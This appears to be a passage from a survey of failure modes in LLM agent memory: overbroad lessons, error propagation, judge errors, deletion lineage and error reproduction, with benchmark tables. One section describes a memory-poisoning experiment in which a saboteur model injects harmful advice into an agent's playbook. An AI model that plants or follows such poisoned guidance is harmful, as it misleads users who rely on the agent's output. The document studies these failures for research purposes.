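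Lessons can become too broad even when the input is narrow. GPT-5-mini rewrote its memory 50 times while seeing only one puzzle, which was about recolouring the largest object. The first version still mentioned maximum size. The fiftieth was too broad to use because it advised the solver to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute" without specifying which attribute.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *UMEM*, approach overfitting as a training problem. They argue that a model asked to extract a lesson often keeps shortcuts that solve only the original question. Their remedy is to train a small model to write and manage lessons, and to reward it according to how each lesson affects similar questions. For every training question, they find the three closest others by comparing embeddings. A frozen model answers each of these neighbours with and without the proposed lesson.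 The lesson's value for one neighbour is:

*u* = (*c*₁ − *c*₀) + *c*₁*c*₀(1 − *l*₁/*l*₀)

Here *c*₁ is 1 if the answer with the lesson is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *c*₀ is the same for the answer without it. The lengths of the two answers, including their reasoning, are *l*₁ and *l*₀. The first term rewards a lesson that corrects a wrong answer and penalises one that spoils a right answer. The second rewards a shorter answer, but only if both answers are correct. Suppose a lesson corrects the answer for one neighbour, spoils it for another, and makes the correct answer for a third neighbour 20% shorter. The rewards are 1, −1 and 0.2, which average about 0.07. The average leaves out the original question, so a shortcut that helps only with that question earns nothing for correctness.

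Ye and colleagues tested the trained model with an agent that ran on Qwen3-8B. On ALFWorld, the agent succeeded on 41.0% of tasks without memory, 40.3% when an untrained 4-billion-parameter model wrote the lessons, and 50.8% when the trained version of that model wrote them. But on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions, training lowered the score from 53.5% to 52.0%, and a smaller trained model did slightly worse on ALFWorld than its untrained version. The training also taught the model when to add or update entries, so these scores don't isolate the benefit of broader lessons.

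Testing a lesson on neighbouring tasks is better at finding lessons that are too narrow than ones that are too broad. If the neighbours of a moving task include a cleaning task, the test can expose a rule that skips the sink. But if all the neighbours of a lamp task are also lamp tasks, the overly broad rule "always use the desk lamp" will pass. A fuller test would add tasks where the lesson shouldn't apply and check that it does no harm there.

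### Distortion and catastrophic forgetting

These failures resemble catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old ability because training on new tasks changes the weights that ability depended on. But an agent's memory doesn't change the weights. A bad lesson misdirects an ability the model still has, so removing the memory restores the agent's original performance.

Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the damage as distortion. Forgetting usually follows a change of task, but their agents got worse while the tasks stayed the same. On 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of consolidation. Forgetting alone also can't explain why the stored lessons contained procedures that had never been correct, such as the rule about matching shapes across the frame.

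Rehearsal, a standard treatment for catastrophic forgetting, mixes old examples into the new training. But mixing can harm agent memory, because a model that sees several task types in one update may merge them. Zhang and colleagues found that mixed batches made the memory decline faster than batches drawn from one task type at a time.

Another of their arguments is weaker. A model writes better lessons from all the episodes together than from the same episodes in a stream, and they treat this as a difference from forgetting. But neural networks also usually learn better from all their tasks together than from one task after another, so this result fits both explanations. Lessons are lost as well as distorted. After the run of 250 puzzles, five of the six puzzle types had no lesson.

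Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, treat such losses as one general problem. They study agents that change their workflows, skills, model weights or memory, and report that adapting to new tasks can damage performance on old ones in all four cases. Let *R*(*t*) be whatever the agent changes at stage *t*, and let *L* be its weighted average loss on earlier tasks, where a higher loss means worse performance. Erosion occurs when

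*L*(*R*(*t*)) > *L*(*R*(*t*−1))

They also derive an approximation for the increase in *L* after a small update:

increase in *L* ≈ ½ *η*² *g*ᵀ*Hg*

The vector *g* is the gradient of the loss on the new task, *η* is the size of the update, and the matrix *H* describes how sharply the loss on the old tasks curves in each direction. An update does little harm if it moves in directions that don't matter for the old tasks. Otherwise, doubling its size roughly quadruples the harm.

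This result explains interference in model weights better than interference in written lessons, because text has no gradient. It also assumes that the agent starts where no small change can improve its performance on the old tasks. This rules out cases where a new lesson also helps with old tasks, although Yu and colleagues acknowledge that interference can be weak or even beneficial when old and new tasks draw on similar abilities.

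Their remedy is to penalise changes that disturb what earlier tasks needed. For memory, this means discouraging the agent from deleting or suppressing entries that were useful before. That could have protected the tip about cooling and cleaning, but it wouldn't correct a false rule or restore a missing condition.

An experiment by Yu and colleagues shows how an overbroad fix can arise outside a memory store. A model repeatedly rewrote an agent's workflow to improve it on complex customer-service tasks. It kept adding checks, which made sense for long tasks, where one malformed result can ruin all the later steps. On simple tasks, the accumulated checks sometimes rejected valid actions and ended the attempt early. When GPT-5.1 rewrote the workflow, the agent completed an average of 41.8% of simple tasks, compared with 52.8% when they added safeguards for the original behaviour.

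That 11-point difference measures the benefit of the safeguards, not the total loss since the start, and it doesn't appear in every domain. With GPT-5 nano, the safeguards raised the score on simple airline tasks from 57.1% to 71.4% but made no difference on simple retail tasks, where the score was 50.0% with and without them. Interference can thus vary widely between domains even with the same method and model, so a designer has to measure it on the agent's own earlier tasks.

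## How errors in stored examples spread to later tasks

Raw episodes don't have the faults described so far, because no model rewords them. But an episode can still contain a mistake, and an agent that reads it as an example may repeat the mistake. If the agent then stores its new attempt, the memory holds the mistake twice, and the agent is more likely to retrieve it in a later task. Error propagation is this copying of a mistake from a stored record into later tasks and then into new records.

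Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that store only episodes. These agents add and delete whole records but never summarise or merge them, so bad consolidation can't explain a decline in performance. The final version, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026), appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Ida (2026), in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, slides for a Japanese reading group, lists the final version's scores, some of which differ from the 2025 scores.

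### How closely agents follow their examples

The 2025 version covers three agents. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing short programs that search a hospital database. AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds. The CIC-IoT agent identifies the type of attack from measurements of network traffic. For each new task, the agent retrieves the most similar past tasks (four for health records, one for driving, three for intrusion detection), which the model reads as worked examples.

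Xiong and colleagues measured how similar each new task was to the retrieved one, and how similar the two outputs were. For health records, they compared the questions by their embeddings and the programs with a tool that detects plagiarism in code. For driving, the similarity of two paths *v*₁ and *v*₂ is

exp(−‖*v*₁ − *v*₂‖²)

which equals 1 for identical paths and approaches 0 as they move apart. For intrusion detection, they compared the traffic features one by one and the answers by their embeddings.

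In all three agents, the more closely a task resembled a retrieved episode, the more the agent's output resembled the output in that episode. Xiong and colleagues call this tendency experience-following. When the agent stored only correct attempts, it succeeded more often when the match was closer, but when it also stored wrong attempts, success stayed low even with close matches.

The correlation alone is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because the plots show running averages over all tasks so far. These averages change slowly, and both can rise as the store fills up, whether or not the agent imitates any particular record. An appendix also describes the measure for driving tasks as a comparison with the correct path, which would measure accuracy instead of imitation. This may be a mistake, since the main text describes a comparison with the retrieved record. Experiments that change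 what the agent stores provide better evidence.

### Four rules for what to store

Xiong and colleagues compared four storage rules on three agents that start with 100 or 180 correct records. Under the fixed rule, the agent adds nothing. Under the add-all rule, it stores every attempt. Under the model filter, it stores the attempts that a language model accepts. Under the strict filter, it stores only attempts that agree with the known correct answer. They describe the strict filter as human evaluation, but they simulated the human by comparing each output with the answer key.

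The final version adds a synthetic agent, RegAgent, which receives a list of numbers *x* and has to predict *y* = *w*ᵀ*x*, a weighted sum whose weights *w* are hidden from it. The agent sees six past predictions and succeeds if its own prediction is within 1 of the true value. Because the researchers know the weights, they can calculate exactly how wrong each stored record is. The final version also compares three model filters. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, as Ida reports it.

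| What the agent stores | RegAgent | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (fixed) | 67.5 | 16.8 | 40.1 | 71.5 |
| Every attempt (add-all) | 55.5 | 13.1 | 32.3 | 59.9 |
| Attempts that GPT-4o-mini accepts | 63.2 | 26.2 | 36.9 | 74.0 |
| Attempts that GPT-4.1-mini accepts | 65.8 | 32.2 | 40.0 | 68.8 |
| Attempts that a specially trained GPT-4.1-mini accepts | 67.4 | 34.7 | 47.4 | 79.5 |
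| Attempts that match the answer key (strict) | 71.0 | 38.5 | 51.0 | 85.4 |

All four agents did worse when they stored every attempt than when they stored nothing new, even though they kept the correct records they started with. The likely reason is that their own attempts displace those records in the search results. The driving agent, for example, will usually find a closer match among about two thousand of its own attempts than among the original 180 records.

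For two of the agents, most of the 2025 scores are almost the same as those in the final version. In 2025, the health-record agent scored 16.9% under the fixed rule, 13.0% under the add-all rule, 31.4% under the model-filtered rule and 38.9% under the strict rule. The driving agent scored 40.5%, 32.5%, 37.0% and 50.9% under the same rules. The exception is the health-record agent's model-filtered score, which was 26.2% with GPT-4o-mini in the final version. The intrusion detector scored between 60.0% and 63.3% under every rule in 2025. Its scores were much more spread out in the final version, probably because the setup changed.

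The number of records can't explain the gap between the filters on the driving task. In the 2025 version, the model filter left the agent with 1,161 records and the strict filter left it with 1,178, yet the scores were 14 points apart. RegAgent supports the same conclusion. Its "model filters" are error limits of 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2, and its strict filter is a limit of 1.0. Each looser limit adds less accurate records, and the score falls steadily from 71.0% to 63.2%.

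Nearly all these runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The 2025 version repeats the driving experiment with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and finds the same trends, but only for the fixed memory and the strict filter, with and without deletion. Those runs confirm that good records help larger models, but they don't test whether storing everything would harm a larger model as much. A more capable model might detect more of the errors in its examples.

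### Comparing the records with error-free copies

To see how much damage the errors do, Xiong and colleagues ran a second version of each driving experiment in which they replaced the path stored in each example with the correct one. The agent retrieved the same past situations in both versions, so the examples were equally similar to the current situation and differed only in quality.

Agents using their own records did worse from the start than agents using the correct paths. The gap widened over the run under the add-all rule and the model filter. Under the strict filter it narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent using its own records did slightly better.

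The "correct" path in that last result is the one a human driver took, and other paths may be just as good. Ida suggests that the agent's own selected paths can therefore beat the human ones, even though correct examples ought to be the best. RegAgent's results fit this explanation, since its correct answers are exact and its own records never beat them.

The immediate gap is good evidence that the agent copies errors, and another test supports this. When Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the paths in a fixed memory, the agent's success dropped quickly within the first 500 tasks. This agent stored nothing new, so its own later attempts could not have caused the drop.

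Xiong and colleagues argue that the agent replicates errors and even amplifies them, but the widening gap alone does not show amplification. Every record in the store is correct at the start, and the agent's own attempts then make up a growing share. That change would widen the gap even if each copy were exactly as bad as its original. To show amplification, researchers would have to compare the error in each output with the error in the record it followed. RegAgent would suit this comparison because its errors are numbers.

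### How a weak judge lets errors in

Outside a benchmark, an agent rarely has an answer key, so a model often has to judge whether an attempt succeeded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of attempts succeed and the judge accepts 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures. If the agent stores every attempt the judge accepts, then 100 attempts add 36 successes and 18 failures to memory, and a third of the stored records are wrong.

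In general, if a share *s* of attempts succeed and the judge accepts a share *a* of successes and *b* of failures, then

share of new records that are wrong = *b*(1 − *s*) / (*as* + *b*(1 − *s*))

The same judge does worse on harder tasks because more of the attempts it evaluates are failures. If only 10% of attempts succeed, three out of four new records are wrong.

Experience-following turns this into a loop. Continuing the illustration, suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time when it retrieves a correct record and 20% of the time when it retrieves a wrong one. If a share *c* of the records are correct and the agent retrieves one at random, its success rate is

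*s* = 0.6*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*)

Without a judge, each new record is correct with probability *s*, so *c* approaches *s* as new records fill the store, and both settle at one third. An agent that starts with only correct records would fall from 60% success to 33%. With the judge, the store settles at 75% correct records and the agent at 50% success. A perfect judge would keep the agent at 60%. The loop can improve or degrade the agent, depending on the filter and the starting point. A real agent searches for similar tasks instead of picking at random, so its errors may also concentrate in one kind of task while its average score still looks good.

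The filters were sometimes very weak. In the 2025 version, the health-record agent had no separate judge and stored any attempt it declared finished. It added about 1,780 records from roughly 2,400 attempts, but only about 750 attempts gave the right answer. More than half of the new records must have been wrong, yet the agent scored 31.4%, compared with 13.0% when it stored everything. Perhaps the agent can still learn how to search the database from a finished program with a wrong answer, but learns very little from an unfinished attempt. If so, knowing whether a record is right or wrong is not enough to predict how much harm it does.

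The driving judge had a different weakness, because its instructions didn't match the measure of success. It was instructed to check whether a path generally heads for the goal, stays in the drivable area and avoids collisions, but the benchmark counts a path as successful only if it is within 2.5 metres of the human driver's path on average. Some of the "errors" the judge accepted may have been safe paths that the human didn't take.

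Training the GPT-4.1-mini judge on 300 labelled examples made it a better filter for all three practical agents and raised the driving score from 40.0% to 47.4%. Choosing a stronger judge helped less reliably. On intrusion detection, the untrained GPT-4.1-mini gave a worse result than GPT-4o-mini (68.8% against 74.0%). Ida questions whether 300 labels per task are cheap, especially when the correct answer is hard to define.

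A judge's mistakes are most dangerous when the agent makes the same ones. Ida points out that experience-following was stronger under the model filters than under the strict one. She wonders whether this reflects a loop in which the judge model approves the kind of output models prefer, the agent imitates it, and the judge approves the imitation too. *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* (2026) describes a similar danger, in which an agent mistakes a wrong but self-consistent attempt for a success and later reuses it. The paper proposes having several different agents attempt the same tasks, having a separate agent draw lessons from the attempts, and storing only the lessons that the group agrees on. This should catch mistakes that only one agent makes. It will do less for mistakes that all the models share, and running several agents on every task takes more compute.

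### Correct records that make bad examples

A correct record can still mislead the agent. Suppose a clinician asks how many patients received a drug during their first hospital stay, and later asks the same about their last stay. Because the questions differ by only one word, the search returns the program written for the first, but the second needs a different program. Xiong and colleagues call the general problem misaligned experience replay, in which a seemingly correct record has limited or even misleading value as an example.

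A filter at the time of storage can't catch such a record, because there is nothing wrong with it. Its later use may reveal the problem. Xiong and colleagues therefore tested rules for deleting records that the agent already holds:

- Periodic deletion removes a record if the agent has rarely retrieved it in the last 200 or 300 tasks. The health-record agent deletes those it never retrieved, and the other two practical agents those they retrieved at most once.
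- History-based deletion waits until the agent has used a record about five times, then removes it if those later tasks went badly on average.
- Combined deletion removes a record that fails either test.

According to Ida, history-based deletion with the strict filter raised the health-record agent's score from 38.7% to 42.1% and the intrusion detector's from 85.4% to 89.6%. It barely changed the driving score (51.0% to 51.8%) and slightly lowered RegAgent's (71.0% to 69.8%). The combined rule saves the most space. In the 2025 version, it cut the health-record memory from 1,012 records to 248 while the score rose by four points.

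Xiong and colleagues attribute the gain to removing misaligned records. For the health-record agent, the deleted records matched their new tasks about as closely as the retained ones did, but the agent's programs resembled the deleted records much less. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the agent may have ignored the records its output didn't resemble, which would make them useless but harmless. The rule can also penalize a good record when the task was hard. When the health-record agent fails, the bad result counts against all four retrieved examples. Ida notes that a better search might avoid many of these mismatches, but nobody has tested this.

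The ACL abstract calls the results of later tasks "free quality labels" for stored records. This holds only if the agent learns the results anyway and can trust them. When Xiong and colleagues used the model judge for both storage and history-based deletion, the intrusion detector's score fell from 60.7% to 53.1% and the driving agent's from 37.0% to 34.0%. The judge's errors had already let in bad records, and now they also caused good ones to be deleted. Periodic deletion, which needs no judge, lowered the score of each of the three agents by about one point or less.

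Deletion is also slow to stop errors from spreading. By the time the agent has used a bad record five times, it may have stored several imitations, and each needs about five uses of its own before the rule can remove it. Wang and colleagues argue that an error can even return through a newly written lesson. A strict filter keeps the first copy of an error out of memory, but it also discards whatever the agent could have learned from the failed attempts.

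Even when the health-record agent could keep only 100 records, the number it started with, choosing them by use and later results still worked better than keeping the original 100. Xiong and colleagues also sorted the tasks into three clusters and presented one cluster after another to change the kind of task abruptly. Scores stayed close to those without the shift. With this shift, however, the health-record agent did better with combined deletion than with the history-based rule alone, perhaps because periodic deletion removes records from the previous cluster.

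### Lessons written without reliable feedback

Bad feedback can also corrupt a memory made of lessons. If the model that writes the lessons for ACE or Dynamic Cheatsheet can't tell which attempts succeeded, it may record a mistake as advice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues examined this on two financial benchmarks. In FiNER, the model labels terms using 139 possible labels, and in Formula it calculates answers from financial data. The model answers each question with its current memory and then updates the memory without seeing the correct answer.

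| Backbone | FiNER, no memory | FiNER, Dynamic Cheatsheet | FiNER, ACE | Formula, no memory | Formula, Dynamic Cheatsheet | Formula, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 62.5 | 78.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.6 | 55.8 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 66.0 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 75.2 | 73.0 | 69.0 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.5 | 59.0 | 63.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

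Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 2.4 to 10.8 points lower than no memory in all seven comparisons. Its rewriting could have lost useful details, but that can't fully explain the lower scores. With DeepSeek-V3.1, access to the correct answers raised the same method's score by 5.9 points on FiNER, to 74.2%, and by 7.0 points on Formula, to 69.5%, enough to beat the no-memory baseline on both.

ACE fell below the baseline only once, on FiNER with DeepSeek-V3.1. Giving it the correct answers raised that score from 67.3% to 76.7%, but on Formula ACE did slightly better without them (78.5% against 76.5%). Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that such methods depend critically on the quality of feedback, and they suggest that the results of running code or a formula can replace an answer key. That would explain why ACE does well on Formula, where it can check a calculation, whereas a wrong label in FiNER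 looks much like a right one. But Dynamic Cheatsheet got worse on the same Formula questions, so the way a method extracts lessons must matter too.

On AppWorld, where a faulty command produces an error message, ACE's performance fell little, if at all, without the correct answers. When it built its playbook before the test with DeepSeek-V3.1, it averaged 57.2% without the answers and 59.4% with them. With GPT-5.1, it did marginally better without them on the normal test set.

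Zhang, Hu and colleagues also corrupted ACE's lessons on purpose. While ACE built its playbook for FiNER, they used a second Reflector, the model that draws lessons from attempts, and instructed it to give harmful advice. Using it at every step lowered the score to 66.7%, four points below the model's score without a playbook. ACE still scored 76.1% when they used it at every fifth step and 78.2% at every hundredth, compared with 78.3% without sabotage. With GPT-OSS-120B as a weaker Reflector that was not told to give harmful advice, the score was still 76.6%.

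The way the two agents read their memories may explain why the driving agent had steep losses while the ACE agent tolerated bad entries. The driving agent sees a single example and has nothing to compare it with. An agent with an ACE playbook sees many entries, so it can weigh a bad one against the others and mark it as harmful. The honest reflections in this experiment also had access to correct answers, which kept good entries coming in. A judge that repeatedly approves the same plausible mistake would be a harder test. It would add the same bad advice whenever the mistake occurred, and the agent would have no reason to mark that advice as harmful, because every task that used it would appear to have succeeded.

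## How an error can return after its lesson is deleted

An error can return after a designer deletes the bad lesson from an agent's memory. The agent may already have followed the lesson in dozens of tasks, and the episodes from those tasks remain in the store, where a model can draw the same wrong lesson from them. Wang and colleagues call it error reproduction when a mistake reappears in a new lesson because the old lesson shaped the episodes the new one was drawn from. In error propagation, by contrast, the agent copies a mistake directly from a record it retrieves.

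### How one faulty rule leads to another

Suppose that in the simulated kitchen a model has written the rule "before heating anything, search the cabinets and drawers for the microwave". The rule is foolish because the list of visible objects at the start of the task already includes the microwave. When the agent has to heat an apple, it retrieves the rule, opens eight cabinets and drawers, then goes to the microwave and heats the apple. The search wastes time, but the agent finishes within its 50-step limit and stores the episode as a success. It does the same with a potato and a slice of bread.

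A model then writes new lessons from these three episodes, without access to the old rule. Because all three succeeded and began with a search, it writes that heating tasks should start with a check of the cabinets and drawers. In a larger kitchen, that advice could make the agent fail the task. One of Wang and colleagues' examples is an agent that searches for the microwave this way until it runs out of steps.

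The designer now deletes the old rule. The new rule and the three episodes are still in memory. If the designer deletes the new rule too, the next round of consolidation can produce another rule from the same episodes.

Wang and colleagues describe this in terms of descendants. A lesson descends from an earlier one if a model wrote it from an episode in which the agent had the earlier lesson in view. The descent can also run over several generations. Let *D* be the stored descendants of a faulty lesson, *R* the set of lessons that the designer deletes, and *M* the episode store. Then

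*D*(after) = *D*(before) \ *R*

*M*(after) = *M*(before)

The sign \ means "without". If *R* contains only the faulty lesson, *D* stays the same, since a lesson isn't its own descendant. *M* stays the same whichever lessons the designer deletes. The damage may not be permanent, because the agent may never retrieve those episodes again and later maintenance may remove the descendants.

The loop resembles model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes as the degradation of generative models trained repeatedly on generated data. In this loop, though, the model's weights stay fixed and only the text in memory changes.

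### How far a deletion has to reach

Privacy researchers have measured a form of the same problem. To make an agent forget a private fact, a user has to delete every text that a model derived from it, and there can be many. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) tested one memory system in which a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns, with related older memories in its context.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) stored invented secret codes in an agent's memory, built a summary and then deleted the original message. When asked directly once, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, revealed the code in about two thirds of cases. Matched agents that had never received the code never produced it. The leak is unsurprising because the summary repeated the original text word for word. In a harder test, memory held the code only as three parts in separate records,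 and the rule for joining them was public. Three models still reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases.

Recovery fell to zero when Saleh and colleagues also removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted message. This requires a complete record of which text came from which. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted or corrected stored items, or changed a tool's interface, in six existing memory systems. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available to the agent. Their own system withdraws everything derived from a changed source before it rebuilds any of it, so none stays available if the record is complete. But a single missing link can hide everything further down the chain. With 1% of the links missing, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, and with 5% missing, 61.8% did.

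Deletion can also remove too much. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, considers a user who tells a chatbot that they live in Paris and later wants it to forget this. Removing the messages that mention Paris isn't enough, because later answers still reveal the city. Ohrimenko's strict rule deletes every message a model wrote with the unwanted one in its context, then every message it wrote with any of those in context, and so on. But chatbots commonly have the previous exchange in context when they reply, so under this rule one deletion can remove the rest of the conversation.

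Agent memory presents the same dilemma. If the agent retrieved the rule about cabinets for every heating task, a strict deletion would remove every later heating episode, including useful evidence about how to operate the microwave. Ohrimenko limits the loss by giving the model only the five most relevant past messages, so that fewer replies depend on any one of them. An agent that retrieves fewer lessons per task would also lose less to each deletion, though it might miss lessons it needs.

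### Three probabilities

To analyse error reproduction, Wang and colleagues consider a single occasion on which a model writes a lesson. They call a lesson "flagged" if it does badly on a fixed test, and define three quantities:

- *q* is the probability that the input is exposed, which means that at least one of its episodes comes from a task where the agent had a flagged lesson in view.
- *α* is the probability that the new lesson is flagged, given that the input was exposed.
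- *η* is the probability that the memory stores the new lesson, given that the input was exposed and the lesson is flagged.

The probability that all three things happen is *qαη*. For example, if *q* is 0.4, *α* is 0.25 and *η* is 0.8, the product is 0.08, so on average eight of every 100 lessons the model writes are flagged lessons that came from exposed input and enter the memory.

The division helps a designer see where to intervene. Leaving exposed episodes out of the input reduces *q* to zero, and refusing to store flagged lessons reduces *η* to zero. Both interventions depend on a test that detects bad lessons.

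The product doesn't prove that bad lessons multiply. Their number can fall even while the loop continues, if maintenance removes more than eight flagged lessons for every 100 that the model writes. The product also doesn't show that exposure causes the model to write flagged lessons, because exposure means only that the agent had a flagged lesson in view, whether or not it followed the lesson. If the model also writes flagged lessons from 25% of its unexposed inputs, exposure makes no difference, yet the product is still 0.08.

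### Do flagged lessons have flagged descendants?

Wang and colleagues looked for the loop in the records of their experiments. For each stored lesson, they compared the agent's success rate on held-out tasks where it retrieved the lesson with its success rate on those where it didn't. They flagged the lesson if the agent had retrieved it at least three times and the success rate was at least five percentage points lower with it. They then checked whether lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves.

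In most of the six settings they were. The largest gap, 55 percentage points, occurred with Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld. Error reproduction would produce this result, but other explanations also fit.

Task difficulty is the most serious of them. A good lesson looks bad if the agent retrieves it mostly on hard tasks, just as a good episode can when episodes are deleted after poor results. The lesson's descendants come from episodes of similar tasks, so the agent will tend to retrieve them on hard tasks too. Parent and descendant may then both be flagged even though neither contains an error.

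Chance can also cause the audit to flag a harmless lesson that the agent has retrieved only a few times. Suppose the agent succeeds on half its tasks whatever it reads. If it retrieves a harmless lesson in three tasks, it has a 50% chance of succeeding in at most one of them, and the audit would then flag the lesson. Wang and colleagues give no group sizes, so readers can't tell how many lessons were near this three-retrieval minimum. They also acknowledge that they didn't check the reported rates against the detailed logs, and that the comparison group includes lessons whose parents had no label.

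Flagging lessons by later success can identify ones that deserve a closer look, but it can't show that a lesson did harm, let alone that it passed the harm on.

Pruning by later success has the same weakness. AutoRefine, a method that Wang and colleagues adapted for their comparison, scores each lesson by the agent's success rate on tasks where it saw the lesson, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of those tasks. Every second round, it deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the lessons that the agent has seen at least three times. A lesson that raises success on a hard task from 0% to 30% therefore scores lower than a useless lesson shown on an easy task with a 90% success rate, if the agent saw both equally often. AutoRefine did worse than an ordinary lesson memory in six of nine settings, but it also searches for and writes lessons differently, so the pruning may not be the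 cause.

### Running the same tasks with and without a lesson

Running the same tasks with and without a lesson, as Ye and colleagues did in training, tests the lesson directly, because task difficulty can't explain a difference. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) require this test before their agent stores anything. The agent adds a new lesson temporarily and keeps it only if it brings a minimum average gain on tasks it should help with, rarely fails on tasks chosen to expose overgeneralisation, and does little harm on tasks the agent already solves. If the lesson helps but fails in a recognisable group of cases, the system narrows its conditions once and tests it again. Tang and colleagues report that 3.6% of the updates they stored this way were harmful. In a preliminary study without the test, errors accumulated as the agent stored more lessons, especially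 when a lesson only had to improve performance on the episode that had prompted it.

This test would probably reject the rule about searching cabinets. If the score counts only success, the rule brings no gain on tasks the agent solves anyway. But the test needs a reliable way to score tasks, and repeated runs take time. It also leaves the old episodes unchanged, so a model may propose the same bad rule repeatedly.

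Wang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of this kind on 30 AppWorld tasks. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills with the same purpose, one containing a correct rule and the other an incorrect one. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. That is about five more tasks with the correct skills and about one fewer with the incorrect ones, and a loss of one task could easily be chance. The experiment also tested only the first step of the loop, because no model wrote new lessons from the resulting episodes.

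In another experiment, on WebShop, GPT-5.5 reviewed each new skill before it entered a lesson memory. This raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%, which suggests that better screening helps. Wang and colleagues then gave the approved skills, as a fixed collection, to an agent that normally keeps no lessons. Its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. No new lesson could have entered the fixed collection, so the fall can be explained without error reproduction. The skills may have distracted the agent from more relevant guidance or been wrong for many tasks.

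### Writing guidance for one task only

Wang and colleagues' three kitchen tasks use their remedy, Anti-Persistence. The agent keeps its episodes, including failures, but any guidance a model writes from them lasts only one task. In the earlier notation, *M* grows and *S* stays empty.

The agent can use its episodes in four ways, which Wang and colleagues call modes. To choose one, it looks up the ten most similar tasks in a log of past mode choices and results. Each logged attempt has a reward, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus a small charge if the model had to write guidance. The agent calculates an average reward for each mode, giving more weight to similar and recent tasks, and then adds an exploration bonus:

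score of a mode = average reward + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

*N* is the number of logged attempts the agent looked up, *n* is how many of them used this mode, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. A mode gets a larger bonus the less often the agent has used it on similar tasks, so a mode that did badly at first gets another chance. Wang and colleagues illustrate the choice with invented results for the egg task, using *N* = 10, *c* = 0.5 and a penalty of 0.20 for writing guidance.

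| Mode | What the agent receives | Uses (*n*) | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The retrieved episodes themselves | 2 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Imitation | Patterns of action from successful episodes | 4 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Strategic | A plan with subgoals, from successful episodes | 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Corrective | Warnings from failed episodes, with one success for contrast | 2 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.19 |

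The agent therefore chooses the corrective mode. In the experiments, the charge was only 0.05. The agent rotated through the modes in the first three of ten rounds, then chose one at random 10% of the time. If the logged tasks were too different, it used overall results instead of local ones.

Discarding the guidance only partly breaks the loop. If temporary guidance leads the agent to search the cabinets, the episode records the search, and a model may recommend it again next time. Under the definitions above, *q* is zero in a fresh run of this design, but only because *q* measures exposure to stored lessons, not temporary ones. The agent can no longer reuse a bad lesson directly, and the model can reassess the evidence each time it writes new guidance. However, the agent also can't reuse a lesson that has proved reliable.

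### How well the remedy works

The table shows the main comparison, which gives the percentage of held-out tasks solved after ten rounds of learning on three benchmarks with three backbone models. ReAct is an agent that alternates reasoning with actions and keeps no memory between tasks. ExpeL edits and votes on a list of rules.

| Backbone and benchmark | ReAct (no memory) | ExpeL | Lessons | Lessons and episodes | Episodes | Anti-Persistence |
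|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 7.2 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 41.6 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 38.0 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 5.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 20.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 88.0 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 84.4 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 50.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 32.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 43.8 | 52.6 |
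| Gemma-4-31B-it, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.7 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, WebShop | 43.3 | 38.6 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 48.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 51.7 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 45.0 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 53.5 | 59.9 |

Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for episodes, 49.0% for lessons and 49.3% for both together. It beat the episode memory in all nine settings, though by only about one point in two of them. Even with its calls for writing guidance, it used fewer model calls than the other memory designs, but the difference is negligible (about 9.3 per task compared with 9.5 for episodes).

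Anti-Persistence's advantage over the plain episode memory partly depends on its settings. On WebShop with Qwen3-Coder-Next, Wang and colleagues tried eight alternative values for the weight of older results and the numbers of records retrieved. All eight scored between 44.7% and 50.0%, below the episode memory's 50.7%. With the same changes on ALFWorld, Anti-Persistence scored 86.0% or higher, still ahead of the episode memory's 84.4%.

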